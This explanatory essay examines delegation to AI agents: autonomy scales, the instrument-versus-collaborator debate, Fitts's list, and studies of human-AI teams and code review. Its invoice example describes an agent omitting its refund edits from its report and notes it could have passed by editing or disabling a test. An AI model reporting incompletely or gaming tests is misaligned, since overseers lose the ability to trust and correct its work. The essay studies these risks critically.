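# Division of labour between people and AI agents, and over-reliance on delegated agents

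## What does a person hand over when delegating to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system, built on a language model, that turns a goal stated in ordinary words into a plan and carries it out over many steps by operating other software. Delegating to an agent means giving it the authority to carry out a task on one's behalf. Engineers and psychologists have studied how to divide work between people and machines since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly for machines whose designers had fixed the procedure in advance. An agent works out much of its procedure during the task, so the person who delegates hands over decisions about how to do the task as well as the labour. This gives rise to most of the later questions about agents, such as how far to rely on them, how to supervise them, and whether to call them tools or partners.

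Programmers were early to delegate tasks to AI agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by the developer Anthropic of its coding agent, Claude Code, which found that users delegated a task in 27% of interactions in January 2025 and 39% in August 2025. These figures come from a company measuring its own product and are more than a year old.

### From goal to report

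An AI agent is built around a large language model, the same kind of system that writes a chatbot's answers. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, who studied agents at work in a computational biology laboratory, use the term "action layer" in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) for everything around the model, meaning the tools, memory and outside services through which a plan takes effect. A tool is any program the model can call by writing a request in a set format. Examples are a file editor, a web browser and a program that runs code. Memory is text that the system stores and feeds back to the model, because the model itself retains nothing between calls.

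These parts work in a loop. The model reads the goal and the record so far and writes out the next action. The action layer performs it and adds the result, such as the contents of a file or an error message, to the record. The cycle repeats with the longer record until the model produces a closing report or reaches a limit on time or cost. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses this process to distinguish agents from basic chatbots, since a chatbot gives one output per query, while an agent goes through many steps that nobody has programmed or directs one by one.

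An ordinary request might begin when a small firm's invoice program fails an automated test, a few lines of code that run the program on a known case and compare the result with the right answer. The owner types to an AI agent: "The invoice program fails its test. Please fix it." The agent reads the error message and finds that the program returned 107.01 instead of 107.00. It plans to find where the program rounds, correct it and run the tests again. It discovers that the program rounds the tax on every line of the invoice, changes this so that it rounds once on the total, and reruns the tests. Now a different test, which covers refunds, fails. The plan had no step for this, so the agent adds one, edits the refund code and sees every test pass. It reports, "Fixed a rounding error. All tests pass."

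The owner never said where the rounding should happen, and the right place may depend on tax rules that aren't in the code. The agent could also have stopped the test from failing by changing the expected figure to 107.01 or by switching the test off. The agent left the change to refunds out of its report, though the owner might have cared about that more than the original one-cent error.

Mittal and colleagues use almost the same request, "fix a piece of code", as their example of an instruction with too little detail to determine how the work gets done. They find that the agent has room to choose when it interprets the request and plans, when it picks actions along the way, and when it decides what to report. The last is easy to forget, but an owner who uses the report to check the work is also relying on the agent's choice of what to include.

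### Action and discretion

Passi and Singh distinguish between delegating action, which is performing a task, and delegating discretion, which is judging what procedure to follow. People have long delegated actions to devices, and Passi and Singh give seatbelts, environmental sensors and navigation apps as examples. With an AI agent, people delegate discretion as well.

In the late 1970s, an experimental manipulator arm could take a nut off a bolt by itself, working from a stored list of commands. It grasped the nut, turned it half a circle and pulled. If the force on the arm showed that the nut was still threaded, it let go and turned again. The arm did the work, but the operator had written every step, including the test for whether to turn again. If the nut had been rusted solid, the arm would have had no other approach to try. An AI agent given the goal "get the nut off" might try one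 that the operator had not chosen.

Discretion is a matter of degree. A navigation app already seems to exercise a little when it picks a route, but a person gives an agent much more, because an agent's choices are broader. Mittal and colleagues contrast agents, which interpret vague instructions across an open-ended range of tasks, with earlier automated systems, which worked within a fixed set of actions and a predefined workflow.

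An agent turns a person's goal into a plan and then carries out the plan. The result can diverge from the goal at either step, a problem Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap. In the first step, the agent may misread the goal, for example by planning only to make a test pass when the person wanted the invoices to be right. In the second, a sound plan may go wrong because a tool fails, or because the agent loses track of something it read earlier or takes a shortcut.

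An agent can use the wrong method and still produce a correct result. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to compute an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used data from a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted error and was scored as correct on the benchmark. After the team went through the steps, the lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". With a less typical fly, the same procedure would have given a wrong number, and the researchers could not have told from a single run's number alone whether the method was sound.

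Passi and Singh distinguish a method from a way of working. A method is a procedure that a community has agreed on and often validated, so that others can trust, repeat or dispute its results. An agent's way of working is whatever sequence of steps it generated for the task at hand. Those steps may match an established method, but nothing in the way an agent operates guarantees that they will. This also matters outside science, wherever a result needs a defensible procedure behind it, such as a set of accounts or a hiring decision.

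A natural response is to write better instructions, but the laboratory team argued over how much a prompt should contain. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions, ready-made helper functions and background. The supervisor worried that the fuller version could "smuggle a solution" into a test of the agent's competence, since the scientists would then have done the scientifically interesting part themselves. Anyone who delegates for practical reasons faces the same trade-off, because short instructions leave the method to the agent, while detailed ones take much of the effort that delegation was supposed to save. In one small experiment by the team, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt cost more to run because the agent had to process more text. The experiment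 was too small to settle how much detail to include.

Even very long instructions will not close the gap completely. A request in plain language describes a result, and usually many procedures lead to it. Some of the choices also do not exist yet when the person writes the request. The owner of the invoice program could not have given directions about the refund test, because the test began to fail only after the first repair. Mitchell and colleagues make a more general version of this argument about testing agents before release. Developers build agents to be flexible across uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions that an agent might take. Instructions that left no discretion would amount to a computer program, and the person who wrote them would not need an agent to interpret them.

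### Levels of automation and of autonomy

People can hand over more or less discretion, and researchers have graded the degrees for almost fifty years. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how a human operator should control remote underwater vehicles at different degrees of automation, and their work produced a ten-level scale. *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, restates the scale in plain words. At level 1, the system offers no assistance. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out an action if the user approves, and at level 6 it gives the user a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 it acts first and then informs the user, at level 8 it informs the user only on request,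 and at level 9 it does so only if it decides this is necessary. At level 10 it acts with no human intervention.

The levels in the lower half of the scale differ in who chooses the action, while those in the upper half differ mostly in whether the person can still object and is told what the automation did. The FAA added a rule that, for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than the fourth level, where it suggests a preferred option. An agent that edits a program after its user clicks "approve" is already at the fifth level.

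A single number can't show how the level of automation varies across different parts of a task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the invoice program, these functions are reading the error message and the files, working out why the total is a cent too high, choosing a repair, and typing it in. The owner could leave everything to the agent except the choice of repair. The owner would then keep the largest share of the discretion, but the agent would still decide which files to read and which explanation to offer.

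Both scales fit a system that performs a known function. But a single agent run can contain hundreds of small decisions of every kind, and recent work grades the person's role in the run as a whole. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the role left to the user.

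| Level | The user's role | Who plans | What the user can do during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Direct everything, and call on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, share out the tasks, take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Give preferences, pause the run, ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve or refuse certain actions, supply passwords, clear obstacles |
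| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the activity log, or switch everything off |

Feng and colleagues illustrate the five levels by taking one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through each level with the same model and tools. The invoice program can be used in the same way. When the owner is the operator, the agent waits in the editor while the owner opens the failing test, decides that rounding is the likely cause and asks for an explanation of that part of the code. The agent then proposes a changed line, which is applied only if the owner accepts it. The owner still decides where to look, what to treat as the cause, which rounding rule is right and whether to change the refund code.

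An owner acting as approver has little say in how the program is repaired. Before the run, the owner can list actions that need permission, such as putting the repaired program into daily use. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments. It finds the cause, picks the rounding rule, repairs both pieces of code and then asks whether it may put the new version into use. The owner can refuse, but is never asked which repair to make. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the agent might ask a consultant what a report should achieve, but it asks an approver only to confirm a format it has already picked. They also worry that an approver who has lost touch with the work will approve without looking, which is one form of over-reliance.

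Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A very capable agent can have low autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has little agency and a lot of autonomy. The person delegating can therefore adjust what the agent can access separately from how often it has to ask.

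Others tie autonomy more closely to capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales, reports the view of Morris and colleagues that higher levels of autonomy arrive as general capability progresses. The method that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also depends on capability. An evaluator first runs the agent on benchmark tasks without help, then adds more help from a user in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. On easy tasks, nearly any agent would be rated level 5, whatever level its developers intended. The claim that autonomy is independent of capability seems safest for strong agents, which developers can make consult the user more often. Outside simple and well-defined tasks, developers cannot make a weak agent succeed by having it consult the user less.

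*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which organisations use to classify the agents they build for themselves by risk, nonetheless adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. The level names can be confusing, because some scales name the AI's role and others the user's. On one scale in *Defining AI Agents*, the consultant is the AI, which acts only when a person calls on it, whereas for Feng and colleagues the consultant is the user, and the agent leads.

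### Before, during and after a run

Whatever the level, somebody has to oversee the agent, which means noticing when its work departs from what the person wanted and correcting it. Mitchell and colleagues observe that with agents this largely falls to the user, who is trying to get a job done at the same time. Passi and Singh divide oversight by when it happens. Steering happens before the run, when the owner of the invoice program might tell the agent to leave the tests alone and to show its plan first. Real-time monitoring happens during the run, when the owner watches the edits, approves some of them or stops the agent as it turns to the refund code. Post-hoc auditing happens after the run, when the owner reads the record to find out what the agent changed and why the tests now pass.

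## Is an AI agent better treated as an instrument or as a collaborator?

How closely people supervise an agent depends partly on what they take it to be. People expect to direct an instrument and answer for the result, but they expect a colleague to suggest methods, warn them early of problems and share some of the blame. Proponents of the instrument view think designers should build and describe AI as a tool that a person directs, while proponents of the collaborator view think designers can and should build it as a partner that shares a task and takes initiative.

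*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces this disagreement to two proposals from the early 1960s. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), J. C. R. Licklider imagined people thinking with a computer much as they think with a colleague whose skills complement their own. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart proposed a system of displays, languages, methods and training that would increase what one person could do, with that person in control of the whole system.

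### The case for an instrument

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is the best-known advocate of the instrument view. He wants designers to build "supertools", which may be highly automated but which users can predict and closely control. Tong gives the example of a digital camera, which senses the light and steadies the image automatically while the photographer keeps fine control over the picture. Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate quantities, whereas on Sheridan and Verplank's scale more automation means less human control. He argues that designers should usually aim for a lot of both.

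McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, quotes the sequence a supertool's user should follow: "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". With a supertool for the invoice program, the owner would see several possible repairs, each with its effect on past invoices, then choose one, start it and watch it run. Shneiderman cares about this order because he wants people to take responsibility for what their devices do, which is reasonable only if they could have foreseen it and stopped it. He also thinks the word "teammate" leads designers to copy human abilities when they could be exploiting what computers can do and people can't.

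In *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, Advait Sarkar (2023) objects to the word "collaboration" for another reason. To collaborate is to labour together, and he asks whose labour makes up the AI's share. With ordinary software such as Photoshop, the programmers are paid and credited for the program, and the designers who use it for their pictures. Most AI systems also depend on people who label examples for the system to learn from, many of them in poor countries. Kenyan workers who helped to train ChatGPT's filters for toxic text earned less than $2 an hour, according to a *Time* investigation that Sarkar cites. Users who call the AI a collaborator credit a machine with skills that it reproduces from these people. Sarkar points out that nobody speaks of a carpenter-hammer collaboration, and he would rather call AI a tool.

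His argument about credit does not depend on how capable the agent is, so it is little help in deciding how to divide the work. The owner of the invoice program could accept it and still not know whether to let the agent choose the rounding rule.

McCarthy reports two general complaints about the instrument view. The first is that its advocates take "teammate" to mean "human teammate", and so reject the word for any machine that falls short of a person. Sarkar does apply that standard, since he asks whether AI behaves like a human collaborator in all important respects. The second is that cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots are too simple to represent work with many interdependent judgements. This complaint is stronger for agents, because a user can preview only the choices that exist before the run, and the choice about refunds arose during it.

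### Shneiderman against Maes

In 1997 Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation at two conferences against Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory, whose group built programs that she called software agents. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) prints excerpts from both debates. Direct manipulation was Shneiderman's term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can reverse it. He showed a program that displayed 1,500 films as dots on a chart and removed films as the user moved sliders. Another chart plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long officials had taken to settle a treatment plan. Some odd lines on it looked like a bug but turned out to be groups of youths whom the police had brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman argued that it was hard to see how anyone could program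 an agent to anticipate such a pattern.

That argument is weaker now that language models can pick out patterns nobody wrote a rule for. His worry about responsibility has held up better. He thought humanlike software would mislead designers, be harder to predict and weaken the user's sense of having done the job.

Maes expected computer users to become so overloaded that they would delegate some of their work, as professors do to their students. The Web changed constantly and had no overall structure that a designer could chart, and most of its new users had no training. She said that even with a perfect interface for repairing her car's engine, she would want someone else to do it. Her group built Kasbah, a marketplace where agents bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to sell a CD within two months, ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and hold out on price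 until near the deadline. Maes accepted the loss of control over details so long as the agent did the job well enough.

Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the title suggests. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, that users must never feel out of control, and that the most successful agents so far had no on-screen character. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" by accepting that software could adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, provided that users could still predict what it would do. They still disagreed about software taking the initiative. The CHI 97 (1997) announcement of the March debate summed up the case for direct manipulation as the claim that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Maes thought that people sometimes want neither, for instance when they would like to hear about a good film without searching for one.

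During that March debate Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. A colleague, Alan Wexelblat, was taking photographs with it at the time, and almost all of them came out blurred because he didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Shneiderman afterwards accepted part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and suggested that Wexelblat might share it for using the camera and the manufacturer for giving no feedback. Autofocus is the kind of automation that a supertool contains, and it still surprised a user who didn't know how it worked.

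### The case for a collaborator

In the passages that Tong quotes, Licklider has people set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while the computer does the routine work that prepares for decisions. The computers of his day could only carry out procedures worked out in advance, and he hoped for help with problems that nobody had yet formulated. Tong calls this a co-equal partnership, which seems to overstate the computer's role. A coding agent that chooses a rounding rule by itself already has more discretion than Licklider gave the computer.

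The collaborator view is strongest when nobody can specify the work beforehand, because each party then has to adjust to what the other finds. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) examined how people do this in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* and identified four requirements. Participants enter a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and give warning before dropping out. They must be able to predict one another. They must also be directable, so that each can change what the others are doing as conditions change. Finally, they need common ground, which is shared knowledge and assumptions that they keep up to date. At an army exercise, the researchers watched a brigade commander telephone a staff officer about a change on a display they could both see, because the technology gave him no way to tell whether the officer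 had noticed it.

Klein and colleagues did not think that machines met these requirements. They judged that no automation available in 2004 or on the horizon could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. McCarthy cites several groups, including Seeber and colleagues (2020), who reply that these are shortfalls of present systems and are not inherent in machines. Others set a lower standard for teamwork by comparing AI with working animals. A search-and-rescue dog does not understand the mission as a human would, yet dog and handler depend on each other and work as a team.

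### A present-day agent as a team player

An agent repairing the invoice program does best on directability, because its owner can interrupt it, tell it in ordinary words to leave the refund code alone, or withdraw its permission to edit certain files. Klein and colleagues called controls of this last kind policies, and recommended them because people can change them during the work without rewriting the machine's code. But people can redirect an agent only if they notice what it is doing. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) therefore pairs directability with observability, meaning that users can see what a machine is doing and what it will do next. An agent's log can show what it is doing, but its plan shows what it will do next only until something unexpected happens.

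Agents do less well on predictability. They are useful largely because they adapt, but Klein and colleagues warned that the more a system adapts, the harder it may be to predict. No biologist would have expected the laboratory agent that Passi and Singh observed to treat one fruit fly as representative of the whole group. A good partner also anticipates what the other person will care about, which the invoice agent failed to do.

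Common ground has changed most since 2004, when Klein and colleagues described devices that could barely interpret their operators' signals, let alone identify their goals. A language model can take a vague request, ask what the owner means, restate the plan and accept a correction. Its common ground with the owner is still limited because it depends on stored text, and a firm's rule for rounding tax, for example, may exist only in the bookkeeper's head. A fluent restatement of the plan may also lead the owner to think they have agreed on more than they have.

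Agents still fall well short of the Basic Compact. Klein and colleagues give the example of aircraft automation that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew. The pilots may learn of the trouble only when the automation nears its limits, and then take over too late or unprepared. The invoice agent hid a problem in much the same way when it left the refund edits out of its report. It could have written that it didn't know which rounding rule applied, but nothing in its design guaranteed that it would. Klein and colleagues thought that machines might one day join a team as a young child or a novice does. That comparison still seems about right for how dependably agents raise problems, although they know more about programming than most novices.

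Advocates of the instrument view could have written much of this list. Shneiderman asked for predictable behaviour, visible status and the power to redirect in 1997. A simple tool such as a hammer cannot meet the other requirements, such as noticing that a partner is in difficulty, negotiating over goals and speaking up when something is wrong. In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) accept both descriptions, expecting AI to serve as an assistive tool and potentially as a teammate, while a human keeps the final decision. The remaining disagreement is therefore about how much initiative to give the machine, and whether its user can still take responsibility for the result.

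### Tool AI and agent AI

People concerned with the long-term safety of AI had a version of the same argument. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", a critique of an organisation that studied the dangers of very advanced AI. He complained that the organisation had neglected what he called tool AI. A tool AI works out which action would best serve a given purpose, shows its answer with the reasons and alternatives, and leaves people to act. His example was Google Maps, which displays a route that the driver can ignore. An agent AI would do the same calculation and then carry out the action. Karnofsky thought that even extremely capable systems could be tools, and that this would remove much of the danger.

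The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs". He argued that organisations that let their systems act will tend to outcompete those that have a person read and approve every recommendation, because human review is slow and expensive. He also argued that acting makes a system more capable. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and which calculations to pursue, so it learns more than a system limited to what it is given.

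K. Eric Drexler offered an alternative to both in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. Some of these services would help develop others. Together they could cover almost any work without needing a single system that pursues broad goals of its own.

Commercial developers have since built agents, as Gwern forecast. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 runnable research systems and defines an autonomous research agent as a system that selects its own next action within at least one stage of research. The development of agents does not refute Karnofsky's claim that tools were possible and safer, and people still use navigation apps and chatbots that only make suggestions.

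The evidence for Gwern's claim about capability is more mixed. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran in a closed loop, with results feeding into the next step. Seven of the loops were mechanical re-runs, and an eighth was supported only by its developers' claims. The only loop with outside validation belonged to a system that predates language-model agents. The survey's sample was small, and it measured whether anyone could verify the results rather than whether the systems were capable. Its findings on verification support Drexler's view. The clearest successes pair a model that proposes solutions with a separate program that checks them, such as proof-checking software in formal mathematics. This arrangement is close to a bounded service. Everyday agents also use narrow tools of the sort Drexler described, but a general-purpose model usually plans the whole task.

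### Does the description change what people do?

Psychologists can study how a description of a machine affects people by keeping the task the same and changing the description. Naito and Shirado (2026) did this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. They read that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted that they would take only Box B. Their choice could not change the contents, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

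Although no AI was predicting anything, 41 of 100 participants in the first study gave up the guaranteed dollar when told that one was, compared with 26 of 100 who read that a random wheel had determined what was in the other box. In a second study, of 601 people, 45.0% gave up the dollar in the AI condition and 15.3% in the random one. A brief conversation with a real chatbot beforehand made no significant difference. In a further study of five rounds, the supposed AI predicted every time that some participants would take both boxes, yet 30.6% of them still gave up the dollar in the last round. People with higher AI literacy were more likely to give up the money, so ignorance of AI does not explain the behaviour.

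Naito and Shirado do not call the choice irrational, because it makes sense to anyone who treats their own decision as evidence of what the predictor foresaw. The comparison with the wheel also changes both the name of the mechanism and whether it predicts at all. Their third study separates these better. In it, 303 people responded to short stories about choices such as a job interview. Participants gave up the sure benefit in 10.6% of cases without a prediction, in 26.7% when an AI had made one and in 36.6% when a human expert had. People evidently give some weight to a prediction labelled "AI", though less than to a human expert's. They might therefore defer more to an agent that presents itself as an expert colleague than to one that presents itself as software. These studies did not test that idea, however, because they involved no delegated tasks and did not compare a "tool" with a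 "teammate".

People seem to assign blame according to what each party does. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) varied the roles of a person and an AI in experiments about a hacking incident. When the person had a medium degree of agency, participants put more of the blame on whichever of the two performed the hacking. In one of these conditions, blame averaged 93.8 for the person and 25.3 for the AI. If this holds for everyday work, people will put less blame on someone who requests a task when an agent carries it out, whatever the developer calls the agent. That would trouble Shneiderman, who wants the user to feel responsible.

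Designers may not fully control whether users see an AI agent as an instrument or a collaborator. McCarthy reviews evidence that people attribute minds and intentions to machines with very little prompting, and that those most inclined to do so also trust the machines more. He advises designers to assume that users will treat an AI system as a teammate, even if they built it as a tool.

### When the agent calls on the person

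In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual arrangement with a system that runs the task and calls on the person, much as an agent calls a file editor. It uses a questionnaire-based profile of what the person can do, what they know and which decisions belong to them. The model breaks the task into parts and turns to the person when a part requires creativity, judgement, private information, preferences or permission. Tang and colleagues say that "tool" describes how the work is coordinated and does not reduce human authority.

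In a test of Human Tool, 16 people planned trips and 16 outlined stories. Each person worked for 15 minutes with Human Tool and for 15 minutes with an ordinary assistant that used the same model and software tools but left the person in charge. Accuracy on the travel plans was 72.7% with the ordinary assistant and 86.7% with Human Tool. Story quality, as scored by a language model, rose from 58.6 to 68.4, and human raters also preferred the Human Tool stories. Story writers reported about a fifth less mental effort with Human Tool, but the reduction among travel planners was not statistically significant.

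These gains are sizeable, but they come from a small study of short, low-stakes tasks and have more than one possible cause. Besides leading the work, the system followed guidelines to offer encouragement, guide people step by step and keep a friendly tone. Better-timed questions or a warmer manner could account for part of the improvement, and leadership may have added little. One participant said that the system "felt like a partner", although its code listed that participant as a tool. Others felt "carried along" by its guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding checkpoints to make the user's control more explicit.

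An agent that runs the work also decides when to consult the owner. If it doesn't see that choosing a rounding rule is the owner's decision, it won't ask. A profile of which decisions belong to the owner helps only with those that someone thought to list.

### A delegate with limited authority

Some researchers would drop both "instrument" and "collaborator". McCarthy describes a school that speaks of "joint activity" and judges the performance of people and machines together. He cites a 2019 study in which chemists working alone identified compounds correctly about 66% of the time and a machine about 72%. When the chemists' intuition guided the machine's data collection, accuracy rose to about 76%. Measuring joint performance is sensible, but it doesn't settle which decisions people and machines may each make.

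Treating the agent as a delegate with limited authority deals with that directly. A delegate acts for someone else, uses judgement within stated limits and reports back. Maes had something similar in mind when she compared her software to a travel agent, and the Kasbah seller had a floor price, a deadline and some freedom within those limits. The invoice program's owner might let the agent edit the invoice code but not the tests, and require it to ask about tax rules and list every file it changed.

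Treating an agent as an instrument, a collaborator or a delegate leads to different working habits. An owner who treats the agent as an instrument chooses the method and starts each step, which keeps responsibility clear but takes up the owner's time. With a collaborator, either side may propose a method or raise a problem, but the owner has to trust the agent to speak up, which present agents do unreliably. An owner who treats the agent as a delegate sets the goal and the limits, lets the agent choose the method, and checks its report against what it did.

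"Delegate" is the best of the three terms for agents that plan and act over many steps. An owner can delegate a task without previewing steps that don't exist yet, and without assuming a commitment that the agent can't make. The other two terms still suit less independent uses. An agent that only explains a line of code on request is an instrument, and exchanging ideas with one over a story outline can reasonably count as collaboration. The same system can also fill several roles in one afternoon. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes consulting an AI, letting it draft a message for review and letting it act on a person's behalf, each of which gives the AI more authority than the one before.

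An AI agent cannot answer for its errors as a human delegate can. A travel agent who books the wrong flight can apologise, pay compensation and lose customers. Software can do none of this on its own account, so when onlookers blame the agent, it serves no useful purpose. Whatever the law eventually says about liability, someone has to agree, before the agent starts work, to answer for what it does. In a small firm that will usually be the person who typed the request.

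## Which parts of a job should go to people and which to agents?

Someone who agrees to answer for an agent's work still has to choose how much of the job to give it. Engineers faced a similar choice about machines in 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, a report for the US National Research Council. It includes a short comparison of people's and machines' strengths, which human-factors researchers now call Fitts's list. According to the list, people are better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts long after learning them, generalising from particular cases, and exercising judgement. Machines are better at responding fast, applying force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and deducing,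 and doing many things at once.

The list suggests the simple rule of giving each function to whichever side does it better. Fitts and his colleagues limited their comparison to "present-day machines", and machines have since gained several of the abilities the list credited to people. Language models recognise patterns and recall facts from an enormous store of text, and the agent that repaired the invoice program improvised when the refund test failed.

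Even an updated list would rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest as it was. Critics call this the substitution myth. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) that automation changes the work people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) If the owner of the invoice program lets an agent write the repair, the owner still has to read unfamiliar code and work out why it looks as it does. That is a different job from writing a repair, and a person may be worse at it.

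### Do people and AI do better together?

Fitts's list compares people and machines working separately, but experiments can also test them together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined on the same task. The paper reports 370 effect sizes from these experiments as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

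Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures the experimenters chose, it would have been better on average to let the stronger party work alone.

The result depended on the kind of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). They did better than either alone (g = 0.19) when the task was to create open-ended content, such as text or images. Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, and the gain there could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with routine parts that AI does well. In most of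 the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

Whether the people or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, combining them produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI outperformed the people, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. One of the pooled studies found both results using the same design. People identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule it at the wrong times.

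This casts doubt on the common advice to keep a person in charge of the final decision, because more than 95% of the systems they examined already did so. There can still be good legal or ethical reasons for that arrangement, but a person who is much weaker than the AI at a given judgement may not improve it by making the final decision.

These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before AI agents were in common use, so evidence about agents has to come from later work. Most tested systems that gave advice. Only three assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, the arrangement closest to delegation. Their average result was slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

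### An agent as a partner in making advertisements

In October 2024, Ju and Aral paired 2,234 people at random with either another person or an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o (*Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2025). Each pair had 40 minutes to make as many advertisements as possible for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones, but only people could submit an advertisement.

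In a study by Ju and Aral, people working with an AI agent produced 50% more advertisements each than people working with another person. Independent raters scored the text from the human-agent teams 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. The human-agent teams' text also varied less from one advertisement to the next. Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. Advertisements from the two types of team performed about equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the advertised report.

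The gain in output is hard to interpret because nobody in the experiment worked alone. In the human pairs, both people had to agree before submitting anything, so some of the 50% gain may come from people with an agent not having to consult a second person. The comparison is better evidence about replacing a human partner with an agent than about giving an agent to someone who had no partner.

In the experiment, people working with an agent left 58% of the text to it, while members of a human pair leave each other 50% on average. Those with an agent also sent more messages and made far fewer edits themselves than people in human pairs. More delegation was associated with better text but not with better images. When people praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points in the minutes around the message. They seem to have learned by trial what the agent did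 well and then given it more of that work. GPT-4o is now an old model, so current agents may not share its weakness with images, but people could easily continue to divide work by trial.

### More code than people can review

Software firms have gone furthest in giving work to agents, and they keep detailed records. Developers normally change a shared program by submitting a pull request, a set of proposed edits that a colleague reads before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

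The company reached the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that growth happened across the company for other reasons, and He and colleagues' main estimate is that AI use was associated with an increase by a factor of about 1.46. They found little evidence that developers had gamed the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have made it shrink. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

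The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled. The company had asked its developers to write more code. This also changed who checked the code, but the official measure of success recorded only the increase in code written.

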